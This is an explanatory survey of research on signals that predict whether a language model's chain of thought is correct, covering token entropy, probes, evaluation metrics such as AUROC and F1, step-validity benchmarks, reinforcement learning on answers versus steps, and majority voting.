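# Global and local signals of correct reasoning in language models' chains of thought

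## What is a correct chain, and what makes a signal global or local?

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. In it, the model breaks the problem into steps and writes out intermediate results. Researchers first got models to do this by putting worked solutions in the prompt. Current reasoning models do it unprompted, and a single chain can run to thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Researchers also call chains traces, trajectories or rationales.

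Someone who asks a model a real question has no answer key, so researchers have proposed many signals of correctness. A signal is a quantity that anyone with suitable access can compute from a chain, and that should differ between correct and incorrect chains. A user might use a signal to decide which answers to check by hand. A developer might use it to choose among several chains for one question, or to stop a bad chain early.

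Many signals apply to individual steps, but research groups divide chains into steps differently. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) splits them at blank lines. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to write markers such as "Step 2:" and splits there. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) groups whole paragraphs into "chunks" that end where the wording marks a change of course, such as a self-correction. One such chunk may contain several of another paper's steps, so "step-level" signals can cover different amounts of text in different papers.

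### Where a signal can be read

The easiest place to look for a signal is the text. A second model can judge each step, or the first model can state how confident it is. Another method is to sample several chains and compare their final answers. Majority voting, for example, picks the most common one. *Confidence over Time* (2026) lists stated confidence and agreement between samples as separate families of methods, but both need only the model's output.

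Token distributions carry more detail. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One can ask how probable the chosen token was (the negative logarithm of that probability is its surprisal), or how spread out the whole distribution was. Entropy measures the spread. With p(t) for the probability of token t, summed over the vocabulary,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

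If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it puts 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other, the entropy is 0.06. High entropy means the model is uncertain about what to write next, but not necessarily about the answer. It may only be choosing between "so" and "therefore". Low entropy can be just as uninformative about the answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that when a word spans several tokens, models are more certain of the later tokens than of the first, probably because the first nearly determines the rest.

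Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a related score that they call token confidence, the average of −log p over the k most probable tokens. It moves in the opposite direction from entropy because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the others become very improbable, and their large −log p values raise the average. For the two distributions above, with k = 2, token confidence is 0.69 for the even split and 2.31 for the lopsided one.

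Signals can also come from a model's hidden states, the vectors of activations it computes at every token and layer. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from such a vector whether the chain is correct. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 3-million-parameter model that they had trained on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six given numbers to reach a target. The probes predict both whether the finished solution will be right and whether the target is still reachable from the numbers currently available.

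Which signals can be used depends on access to the model. Text signals work on any model, but the method of Freja and colleagues needs the full output distribution at every token. Commercial services do not supply this, so they worked with open models of 7 billion parameters.

### Ways for a chain to be wrong

Most studies label a chain by its final answer alone. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, objected that this label can misjudge the reasoning. A chain whose only mistake is in the last step counts as wrong, and a nonsensical chain that reaches the right answer counts as correct.

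The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria for judging a step into four kinds. A step is grounded if it is true to the question and any evidence supplied with it. It is valid if it contains no error, which usually means that it follows from what came before in logic or question answering, and that the calculation is right in mathematics. It is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. It has utility if it helps reach the correct answer.

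A short problem from Wang and colleagues can illustrate each of these ways a chain can go wrong. Two sisters start with 32 chocolates (Leah's) and 42 (her sister's) and eat 35 of them, and the model has to work out how many remain.

| Chain | Submitted answer | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 | Nothing |
| 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 39 | 74 | The final answer only |
| Leah had 23; 23 + 42 = 65; 65 − 35 = 30 | 30 | Groundedness of the first step, and so the answer |
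| 32 + 42 = 84; 84 − 35 = 39 | 39 | Validity of both steps |
| 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 | Coherence |
| 42 − 32 = 10; 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 | Utility of the first step |

In four of the five damaged chains, checking the final answer either misses the error or flaw or cannot show where it is. Real models also produce chains like the fifth, where the steps are sound but the submitted answer is wrong, though it looks contrived. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) includes a chain in which the model Qwen3-8B established that the director of "Moonstruck" was born before the director of "Please Give", and then answered "Please Give".

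In the chain that misreads 32 as 23, the arithmetic in both sums is correct, and each sum follows from the step before it. A grader who checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones will fault only the misreading, while a grader who compares each intermediate number with a reference solution will fault every step. Both could reasonably say they measure step correctness.

Coherence is the least clearly defined of the four. In the shortened chain, the number 74 appears without explanation, but the step is still valid in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense because a reader can deduce it from the question. How much a writer may leave out is subjective, and Lee and Hockenmaier point to two datasets whose annotators disagree on whether the same trivial step is necessary. Wang and colleagues define coherence more narrowly as correct order, meaning that no step may depend on a later one. The two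 definitions give the same result for a shuffled chain but can give different results for a chain with a missing step. Freja and colleagues use the word for the similarity of the token distributions in neighbouring steps.

Utility can also be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, a step is useful if it belongs to a correct solution, and 42 − 32 = 10 clearly does not. Under the second, a step's utility is the probability of reaching the right answer from that point on. Noting that the sister has ten more chocolates probably changes that probability very little, so the same step passes under this definition.

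A chain can meet all of these standards and still be unfaithful, meaning its text does not reflect the computation that produced the answer. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found only weak or inconsistent associations between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, so a measure of one is a poor measure of the other.

### What authors mean by "global" and "local"

Both words are common in this literature, and there is no standard usage.

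Some authors use "global" for a signal that relates the chain to its final answer. Freja and colleagues average the token distributions within each step and measure how far each average is from the final step's average. Chu and colleagues say a chain has global sufficiency if it pursues what the question asked for and its claims, taken as premises, establish the submitted answer. The distance between distributions can shrink steadily as a chain approaches a wrong answer, whereas sufficiency is a judgement about logic.

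Other papers use "global" to mean a summary of the whole chain. The global measure that Fu and colleagues criticise is the average token confidence over the whole chain. Gwak and colleagues call a chain globally uniform if a quantity such as entropy varies little across its steps, and they measure this by its variance. Neither measure depends on the final answer as such, or on the order of the scores, since shuffling the scores changes neither the mean nor the variance.

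"Global" can also describe the context needed to judge a single step. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a check that a step's conclusion contradicts neither the question nor any earlier conclusion. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reconstructs the state of the reasoning as a tree, with the results established so far and the hypotheses still open. In a logic puzzle from its data, step 88 derives in different words what step 68 had already established. This repetition is visible in the tree but not in the wording of step 88.

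"Local" also has several meanings. It can refer to a single step, as when Prasad and colleagues test whether a step's conclusion follows from the premises stated in that step. It can refer to two adjacent steps. Freja and colleagues measure the distance between the distributions of adjacent steps, and Gwak and colleagues call a chain locally uniform if it changes gradually from one step to the next. In the work of Fu and colleagues, it refers to a sliding window of, for example, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, which ignores step boundaries and can cover many steps. *ReasoningFlow*, a 2026 study of how reasoning models check themselves, applies "local" and "global" to the model's own behaviour. Local verification catches an error during reasoning, and global verification reviews the whole solution after a first answer.

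Some of these usages conflict. Chu and colleagues call a chain locally sound if each step is supported by the evidence and all the preceding steps. Checking this requires almost the same context as the check that Prasad and colleagues call global. Nwadike and colleagues call reachability of the target local, although it depends on every move the model has made and every legal move that remains. Li and colleagues class process reward models (models trained to score each step of a chain) and token confidence as local, because neither records which earlier results a step depends on. Token confidence is local in the sense that it is read at a single token, but that token's probability depends on all the text before it.

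The results cannot simply be pooled, because the papers make different comparisons and use different targets. Freja and colleagues report that local signals mostly beat global ones, comparing signals from adjacent steps with signals from the final step. Fu and colleagues also favour local signals, but they compare a window with an average. Li and colleagues report that a global view beats local signals, comparing a tree of results with several detectors that need less compute. Freja and colleagues predict whether the final answer is right, while Li and colleagues also asked human annotators to confirm individual faulty steps.

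A workable convention is to classify a signal by what its score is computed from. A signal is global if it depends on the whole chain or on how the chain relates to its final answer, and local if it comes from one step, a pair of adjacent steps or a short stretch of tokens. The score of the lowest-scoring window in a chain is local because it is computed from that window alone, even though finding the window means scanning the whole chain. A verdict on one step that draws on all the steps before it fits neither label well, so it is better to describe its inputs than to choose a label.

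### How to tell whether a signal works

A signal is usually evaluated by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three correct chains score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain, only the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A signal unrelated to correctness would get about 0.5, and a signal well below 0.5 tends to score incorrect chains higher than correct ones.

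AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it at 0.89. It therefore cannot show whether chains that score 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measure that property, called calibration, separately. The choice of pairs also matters because, if the chains answer different questions, a high AUROC may partly reflect which questions were easy. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also compare chains sampled for the same question.

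Best-of-N accuracy measures how often the signal selects a chain with the right final answer. For each question, one samples N chains and keeps the one with the best score. The baseline is the mean accuracy of all the chains, which a random pick would achieve on average. If the six chains above all answered one question, the chain with the best score would be the one at 0.9, which is correct. If the incorrect chain at 0.6 scored 0.95 instead, the AUROC would fall to 0.67, still better than chance, but the selected chain would be wrong. Best-of-N accuracy depends only on the top-ranked chain for each question, and it counts that chain as a success if its final answer is right, even if its steps are invalid.

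Other measures need a threshold, and chains that score above it are accepted as correct. Precision is then the share of accepted chains that are correct, recall is the share of correct chains that are accepted, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). With the original six scores and a threshold of 0.5, precision, recall and F1 are all two thirds. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises F1 to 0.86, although the signal has not changed.

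Plain accuracy, the share of chains labelled correctly, goes badly wrong when one outcome is rare. Freja and colleagues had 33 correct and 201 incorrect chains from the model Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. Labelling every chain incorrect would be right 86% of the time. One of their classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.89 on held-out chains, which sounds good until one sees its F1 of 0.33 and its AUROC of 0.56. (With only 33 correct chains to divide between training and testing, even those two figures are rough.)

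F1 reveals the problem here because it treats the rare outcome as the positive class. When most chains are correct, as in the data of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, F1 can be misleadingly high too. If 80% of chains are correct, a classifier that accepts every chain gets an F1 of 0.89, but its AUROC is only 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct chains and its accuracy on incorrect ones, is also 0.5.

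## How often do sound steps and right answers come apart?

A line of code can check a final answer, but checking the steps may take an expert. If valid steps and right answers nearly always went together, researchers could test a signal against answers alone with little harm, because a signal that found invalid steps would also find wrong answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues for checking the two separately, partly because people use chains for more than the answer. A student may learn from a chain, and a software agent may act on each step, so one bad step can do damage even when the final answer is right.

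### Right answers with invalid steps

In the best-known result, the rate of invalid chains with correct answers reaches 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level math problems. The figure, which Lee and Hockenmaier cite in their survey, comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for which mathematicians with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step, if any, in each of 3,400 model-written solutions.

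The problems come from four existing sets that range from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to Olympiad questions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some models put paragraph breaks after every line and others rarely use them, so a separate model redivided each solution into steps of similar size. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept or the lack of a necessary justification.

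One of the solutions shows why the annotators marked only the earliest error, which meant they didn't have to judge the steps after it. The task is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and gets cos(−28°). It then uses the fact that cosine is an even function to get cos(−28°) = cos 28°. This step is true, but the −28° comes from the earlier error (the right answer is 152), so graders could disagree about whether to count the step as correct, as they could about the sums that followed the misreading of Leah's chocolates.

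Zheng and colleagues had three annotators assess each solution, added up to two more if the first three disagreed, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. They selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The table shows what the annotators found in those with right answers.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | With an invalid step | Share | AUROC of a perfect step checker |
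|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 0.98 |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 0.91 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 0.84 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 0.74 |

The last column follows from the counts. A perfect checker would give 1 to a solution with no invalid step and 0 to any other. Every wrong-answer solution in the benchmark contains an error, so it gets 0. A right-answer solution scores higher than a wrong-answer one if all its steps are valid. Otherwise the two tie, which counts as half. On Omni-MATH that gives 0.482 + 0.518/2, or 0.74, so a perfect checker would look mediocre there if a study tested it against final answers.

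The 51.8% is a share of the solutions with right answers, not of all solutions. Lee and Hockenmaier connect it with shortcut reasoning, in which a model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes an invalid chain around it. The counts cannot establish that, because a solution in which the model infers the right value from a pattern but never proves it also has an invalid step under these rules. Annotators did not record error types, so nobody knows how many of the 259 solutions contain a false statement and how many only leave something out.

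The annotators also found the task hard. The first three agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 80.1% of the flawless ones, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions for lack of agreement. The exact rate on Omni-MATH could therefore be quite inaccurate. The rise with difficulty is much more reliable, since it appeared for all the models. The rates may not hold for current reasoning models, because the solutions averaged between five and nine steps, while today's chains are far longer and often contain wrong turns that the model later corrects.

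The opposite mismatch, a wrong answer after flawless steps, made up less than 1% of cases, and Zheng and colleagues removed them. Such cases should be rare in mathematics because the answer usually appears in the last step, and an unsupported answer makes that step invalid.

### Flaws that spare the answer

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, examined whether the relevance and coherence of steps explain why some flawed chains reach the right answer and others don't. A step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and deals with a necessary part of the solution. It is coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. They label correctness separately, so a step that follows logically from a wrong number can be coherent but incorrect.

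Experts in mathematics education labeled each step of 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems. Half of the solutions had at least one invalid step. The MATH sample can't be used to measure how often flawed solutions reach the right answer, because it includes only solutions with right final answers. Among the flawed GSM8K solutions, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest.

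That is a large difference, but it comes from only about 50 flawed solutions. If they were split evenly between the two groups, the counts would be 13 out of 25 and 6 out of 25, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The direction is still plausible, because a slip in one calculation may never affect the answer, while a step that doesn't follow from anything before it suggests that the solution as a whole has gone wrong.

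Do and colleagues then told two reasoning models to keep every step relevant and coherent, and average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations rose by 1.1 percentage points. That is about a third of a problem on each 30-problem examination, too small a gain to distinguish from noise with three runs. Filtering training data had a larger effect. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 solutions whose steps were all judged relevant and coherent got 36.7% of its test problems right, compared with 30.0% after training on 1,000 solutions that an earlier method had selected for difficulty, diversity and quality.

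Their automatic method for the filtering, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), shows a language model the question and the steps up to the one it is judging. It hides the later steps because knowing how the solution turned out may influence how the model judges earlier ones. On the GSM8K sample, hiding the later steps raised a small model's agreement with the human labels for step correctness from 63% to 90%. The small model was Qwen2.5-7B. For GPT-4o, agreement rose only from 90% to 93%.

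CaSE hides the later steps from the judge, but it also makes the job easier, because the judge labels one step at a time instead of a whole solution. That alone could explain why weak judges gained so much and strong ones so little. Removing hindsight may not be the reason for the gains, since it should have improved judgements of relevance and coherence as well. The small judge agreed with the experts on relevance 80.5% of the time under both methods, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on coherence when it could not see the later steps.

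### Sound steps with wrong answers

Wrong answers after sound steps are far more common in multi-hop question answering, where a model must combine facts from several passages. Chu and colleagues counted them most carefully. They score local soundness (L) as 1 if the evidence and the earlier steps support every substantive step, and as 0 otherwise. A step is substantive if it contributes a fact, an inference or a calculation, so headings and plans do not count. They split global sufficiency (G) into two parts. Alignment (A) is 1 if the chain is directed at the question that was asked, and closure (C) is 1 if the chain's claims establish the submitted answer. G = A × C, and a response falls into the "local-global gap" when L = 1 and G = 0. The "Please Give" response falls into this gap because its chain is sound and aligned, but the submitted answer is the film that the chain ruled out, so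 C = 0.

Chu and colleagues started with 1,300 questions from three datasets and kept the 866 whose evidence supported the reference answer and no other. Otherwise, a defective question could be mistaken for a reasoning failure. Three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B) answered each question once, with any long reasoning mode turned off, giving 2,598 responses. Two people labelled each response in stages. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and closure before seeing the reference answer. Another annotator settled the 823 responses whose labels conflicted or failed a consistency check.

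| | Globally sufficient | Globally insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Locally sound | 1,914 | 145 |
| Locally unsound | 371 | 168 |

The 145 gap cases make up 46.3% of all globally insufficient responses. In 69 of them, the chain established the reference answer but the model submitted a different one, as with "Please Give". In 51, the chain was aimed at the wrong target, and in 25 it ended before establishing an answer. The reverse mismatch was more than twice as common, with 371 responses in which the argument held together from question to answer but relied on at least one unsupported step.

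A globally sufficient argument holds together, but it can still reach a wrong answer if it starts from a false claim. In 199 responses, the argument was globally sufficient and the answer was wrong. Of the 484 wrong answers, 132 (27.3%) came after steps that were all sound. The published counts imply that at least 187 of the 2,114 right answers (about 9%) came after an unsound step.

More than a quarter of the wrong answers here followed sound steps, compared with less than 1% in the mathematical benchmark. Much of this difference probably comes from the rules for judging steps. Chu and colleagues don't treat the submitted answer as a step, and they don't count a missing premise or a wrong target as unsound. Zheng and colleagues count missing justifications as errors, and under their rules the answer "Please Give" would be an invalid last step.

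On the 2,598 question-answering responses, a perfect checker of local soundness would predict whether the final answer is right with an AUROC of about 0.82. It would miss the 132 wrong answers with sound steps.

### Which checkers catch the gap

RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore compare a response with its evidence. RAGAS and VeriScore split the response into claims and compute the share that the evidence supports, while AlignScore scores each step against the passages. Chu and colleagues compared these tools with two judges that are not given the evidence. The alignment judge is given the question and the chain, and the closure judge estimates whether the chain implies the submitted answer. The table gives the percentage of failures that each method caught at a threshold where it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 responses with no failure.

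| Tool | All gap cases | Wrong target | Incomplete reasoning | Answer differs from chain | Unsound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 8.7 | 40.8 |
| VeriScore | 9.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 39.5 |
| AlignScore | 6.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alignment judge | 42.1 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 17.4 | 51.8 |
| Closure judge | 42.8 | 13.7 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 13.7 |

The evidence checkers' weak results on gap cases follow almost directly from the definition. In a gap case, the evidence supports every step, so a tool that measures support should find nothing wrong. AlignScore uses only the steps, and its AUROC on gap cases was 0.47, about chance. RAGAS and VeriScore also use the submitted answer, which may be why they did somewhat better (0.68 and 0.64). The alignment and closure judges check something other than support and catch different kinds of failure, but each missed more than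 half of the gap cases.

In the table, the alignment judge caught 51.8% of the responses with unsound steps, more than any evidence checker, although it had no evidence to compare them with. This is partly because unsound steps and wrong targets tend to occur together. By the study's own labels, 26% of the chains with unsound steps also pursued the wrong target, compared with 2.5% of the sound ones.

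Chu and colleagues also tried to eliminate the gap through training. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses raised average accuracy across the three models and datasets from about 80% to 88%, but it also raised the gap rate from 5.4% to 10.7%. The models made fewer unsupported claims but more often failed to connect their claims to the question or the answer. Their own method, E-Closure, trains on pairs of examples and requires that a change to the evidence change the first step that depends on it, a change to the question change the chain, and a change to the chain change the answer. It reached 92.8% accuracy with a gap rate of 6.2%, still slightly above the untrained models' rate. A language model supplied the labels for this comparison, and humans checked a sample.

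### Does rewarding right answers make the steps valid?

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several chains for a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains with right answers more likely. The studies below all use a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each chain's reward with the average for its group. The reward usually depends only on the final answer and applies equally to every token in the chain, so training reinforces invalid steps in a successful chain as much as valid ones.

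Training of this kind could still make valid steps more common, if they lead to right answers more often than invalid steps do. But Zheng and colleagues point out that on hard problems, a good share of the rewarded chains would contain an invalid step. The actual effect on validity is difficult to measure when steps are written in ordinary language, because someone has to judge them.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) avoided this problem by using mazes. They trained small models from scratch to write out an A* search of a 30-by-30 grid and then give a path through it. A* keeps an open list of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds g, the number of moves from the start, to h, an estimate of the moves still needed (here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal). It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest g + h, closes it and puts its free neighbours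 on the open list, until it closes the goal. Each line of the chain records one of these operations, with the cell's coordinates, g and h.

A program can replay such a chain exactly, and it rejects the whole chain if any operation is invalid. For example, a chain fails if it enters a wall, closes a cell that was never on the open list, or submits a different path from the one it found.

One model learned from loop-free mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm. It found a path through 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and about 97% of its successful chains were valid. Another model learned from mazes with randomly placed walls, in the style of the earlier Searchformer project. It found a path through 56.2% of new mazes of that kind, and 81.1% of its successful chains were valid.

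In models that had learned from correct searches, the replay check was a very good guide to the answer. In the published results of the Searchformer-style model, pooled over all five kinds of test maze, about 97% of valid chains ended in a right path, compared with only about 10% of invalid ones. The AUROC of validity was about 0.92, far better than most of the signals in this literature. The checker's rules explain part of this, because a chain whose search disagrees with its path counts as invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that validity does not reliably predict a right answer, but they use a very strict test, which requires every right path to come with a valid chain.

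A related experiment better supports their scepticism. They shuffled the training data so that each maze was followed by the search for a different maze, then by its own correct path. Models trained on this data never wrote a valid chain. Yet the Wilson version found 83.3% of paths, slightly more than its counterpart trained on correct searches, and the Searchformer-style version found 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for its counterpart. A model trained on Wilson mazes and paths without any searches found 10.0%. Writing a search evidently helped these models for some reason other than the search's content.

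The content may matter more for larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. On one unfamiliar kind of loop-free maze, it succeeded 99.3% of the time after training on correct searches, 76.6% after training on shuffled searches, and 78.2% after training on paths alone, so the shuffled searches did not help in that test.

They then applied GRPO to the small models, with these results on each model's own kind of maze.

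| Searches in the training data | Kind of maze | Right paths, before and after | Valid chains among right paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wilson | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Correct | Searchformer-style | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Shuffled | Wilson | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Shuffled | Searchformer-style | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Success rose in every case, while validity rose slightly, fell by almost half or stayed at zero. For the Searchformer-style model with correct searches, validity also became a weaker signal of a right answer. Pooled again over the five kinds of maze, the share of invalid chains that ended in a right path rose from about 10% to 53%. The AUROC of the replay check therefore fell from about 0.92 to 0.73, even though the check was as exact as before. A developer who had tested a step checker before such training could not assume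 that it would predict answers equally well afterwards.

Each of these results comes from a single run of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much another run would differ. The paper includes a second Searchformer-style model, trained from a different random start, with much lower validity figures even before GRPO, between 18.7% and 62.3%. These seem to be shares of all responses rather than successful ones. If so, validity among correct paths was between 91% and 98%, higher than in the original run.

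The link between steps and answers was weaker on harder mazes, as it was on harder problems in the mathematical benchmark. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on Wilson mazes whose searches took between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its successful chains were valid. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model found only 16.2% of the paths, and 51.8% of its successful chains were valid.

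### Chains in ordinary language

Mazes are very different from the word problems on which people usually train and test models. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small general model, on the word problems in GSM8K. They asked GPT-4o to translate each response into first-order logic and look for false premises, false rules, arithmetic mistakes and wrongly formatted answers. They call a chain coherent if it has none of these errors. On the problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its chains were coherent, while 0% of the original model's were.

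The original model's 0% follows from how Samineni and colleagues measure coherence. They assess it only where the final answer is right, and the original model got all of these problems wrong, so it would have scored 0% even if every step it wrote had been perfect. The same rule undermines their conclusion that reinforcement learning makes chains more coherent without necessarily making the answers right. Their experiment could not have found a coherent chain with a wrong answer, because their definition rules it out.

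On the problems that both models solved, which allow a fairer comparison, the trained model did better than the original, with up to 96% of problems counted as coherent. However, some of these figures come from 4 or 16 attempts per problem, and a problem then counts as coherent if at least one of the right attempts has no error. This favours a model that is right more often. If each right attempt has an 80% chance of being free of errors, a model with one right attempt per problem would score 80%, while a model with three would score 99%, even though its chains are no better. Figures from a single attempt per problem don't have this bias.

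Modest differences between two models mean little in any of these comparisons because the judge, GPT-4o, is weak. It was right on 57.8% of the responses that people had labelled. Half of those responses had no errors (100, with 25 for each of the four types of error), so always answering "no error" would have been right 50% of the time. GPT-4o did worst on formatting errors, which disappear when a response is translated into logic, so it may have done better on errors of reasoning.

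If rewarding answers does not reliably improve the steps, one could reward the steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used the same small model, dataset and training method, and varied the reward. An outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Their process reward is the share of steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The mixed rewards are weighted averages,

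R = λ R(process) + (1 − λ) R(outcome).

They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the validity of the chains on 45 of them. They counted a chain as valid if it had no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid chains |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process 0.9, outcome 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |

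According to the abstract, rewarding only the process produced chains with higher step validity than rewarding only the outcome. The paper's results show the reverse, with 22% of chains valid under the process-only reward and 40% under the outcome-only reward. With 45 problems, that is 10 valid chains against 18, so the difference may be chance. The drop from the untrained model's 25 valid chains to 10 under the process-only reward is less likely to be chance. Accuracy nearly doubled at the same time, though part of that rise may come from the prompt, since the untrained model had to answer without reasoning step by step.

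A reward for correct steps can produce fewer valid chains because it depends on whether each step matches a list of reference calculations, not on whether the step follows from the ones before. A model can earn the reward with a chain that repeats itself or digresses, as long as enough of the numbers match. Chains from process-only training differed from the reference in length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for chains from outcome-only training. GPT-4o also found many contradictions in the process-only chains, and even their share of matching steps was lower, at 64% compared with 77%.

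Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have fixed most of this, but Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. They also found that a reward weighted 0.1 on the process and 0.9 on the outcome gave 49.3% right answers, below both the even mixture (57.4%) and the outcome reward alone. They attribute this to a conflict between the two signals, but with only one run per condition, ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

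## Does agreement on the final answer show that a chain is right?

Because steps are hard to judge, many signals measure only whether a model keeps giving the same answer. One method is to sample several independent chains and compare their answers. Another is to interrupt a single chain, make the model answer immediately, and compare that answer with its final one. A third is to delete the end of a chain and check whether the model reaches the same answer when it continues from that point.

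These tests measure how stable an answer is without using the reference answer, and a stable answer can be wrong. A model that has learned a false fact, or misreads a question the same way every time, will repeat its mistake as reliably as it repeats a right answer.

### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting for chains, in which they sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common answer. They hypothesized that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Models have long since exceeded those scores, but voting is still the usual baseline.

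Wrong chains sometimes reach the same answer. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the answers from 99 chains that Llama-3.1-8B generated when asked who wrote the novel "Intensity".

| Answer | Chains |
|---|---|
| Stephen King | 47 |
| Dean Koontz (correct) | 42 |
| Eight other answers | 10 |

Sampling more chains would probably not fix this. As the number of chains grows, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often. The vote becomes increasingly certain to be right if 60% of chains are right, but increasingly certain to be wrong if only 30% are right and a wrong answer is more common.

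On hard questions, voting can make a right answer less likely more often than it makes one more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tests small models on the 198 problems of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the problems for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model whose accuracy was already near chance. Overall accuracy need not have fallen, because a rise from 60% to 100% on one problem outweighs a fall from 30% to zero on another. But agreement among the chains did not help identify the problems where voting does harm. A rule that used agreement to decide how many chains to sample changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, compared with always sampling 64.

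In the "Intensity" example, the sample contained the right answer, but voting didn't select it. Marina and colleagues trained a small ranking model to choose better, using the vote count, the length of each answer, its closeness in meaning to the other answers, and two measures of similarity within and between chains. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the ranker did better with 18 chains than voting did with 99. Closeness in meaning would not have helped with "Intensity", because the wrong answer, "Stephen King", was also the closest to the rest.

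### Why wrong answers coincide

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, self-consistent errors. They took a model's most probable response to a factual question, sampled 15 more, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning. In Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer.

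They also tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the errors varied between samples and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The second figure follows almost directly from the definition, because if every sample agrees on a wrong answer, the entropy is zero and no right answer can score as more certain.

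Methods that don't compare samples also did worse on these errors. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for the probability of the response, and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe on the model's hidden states. A different model may help detect such errors, because they are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

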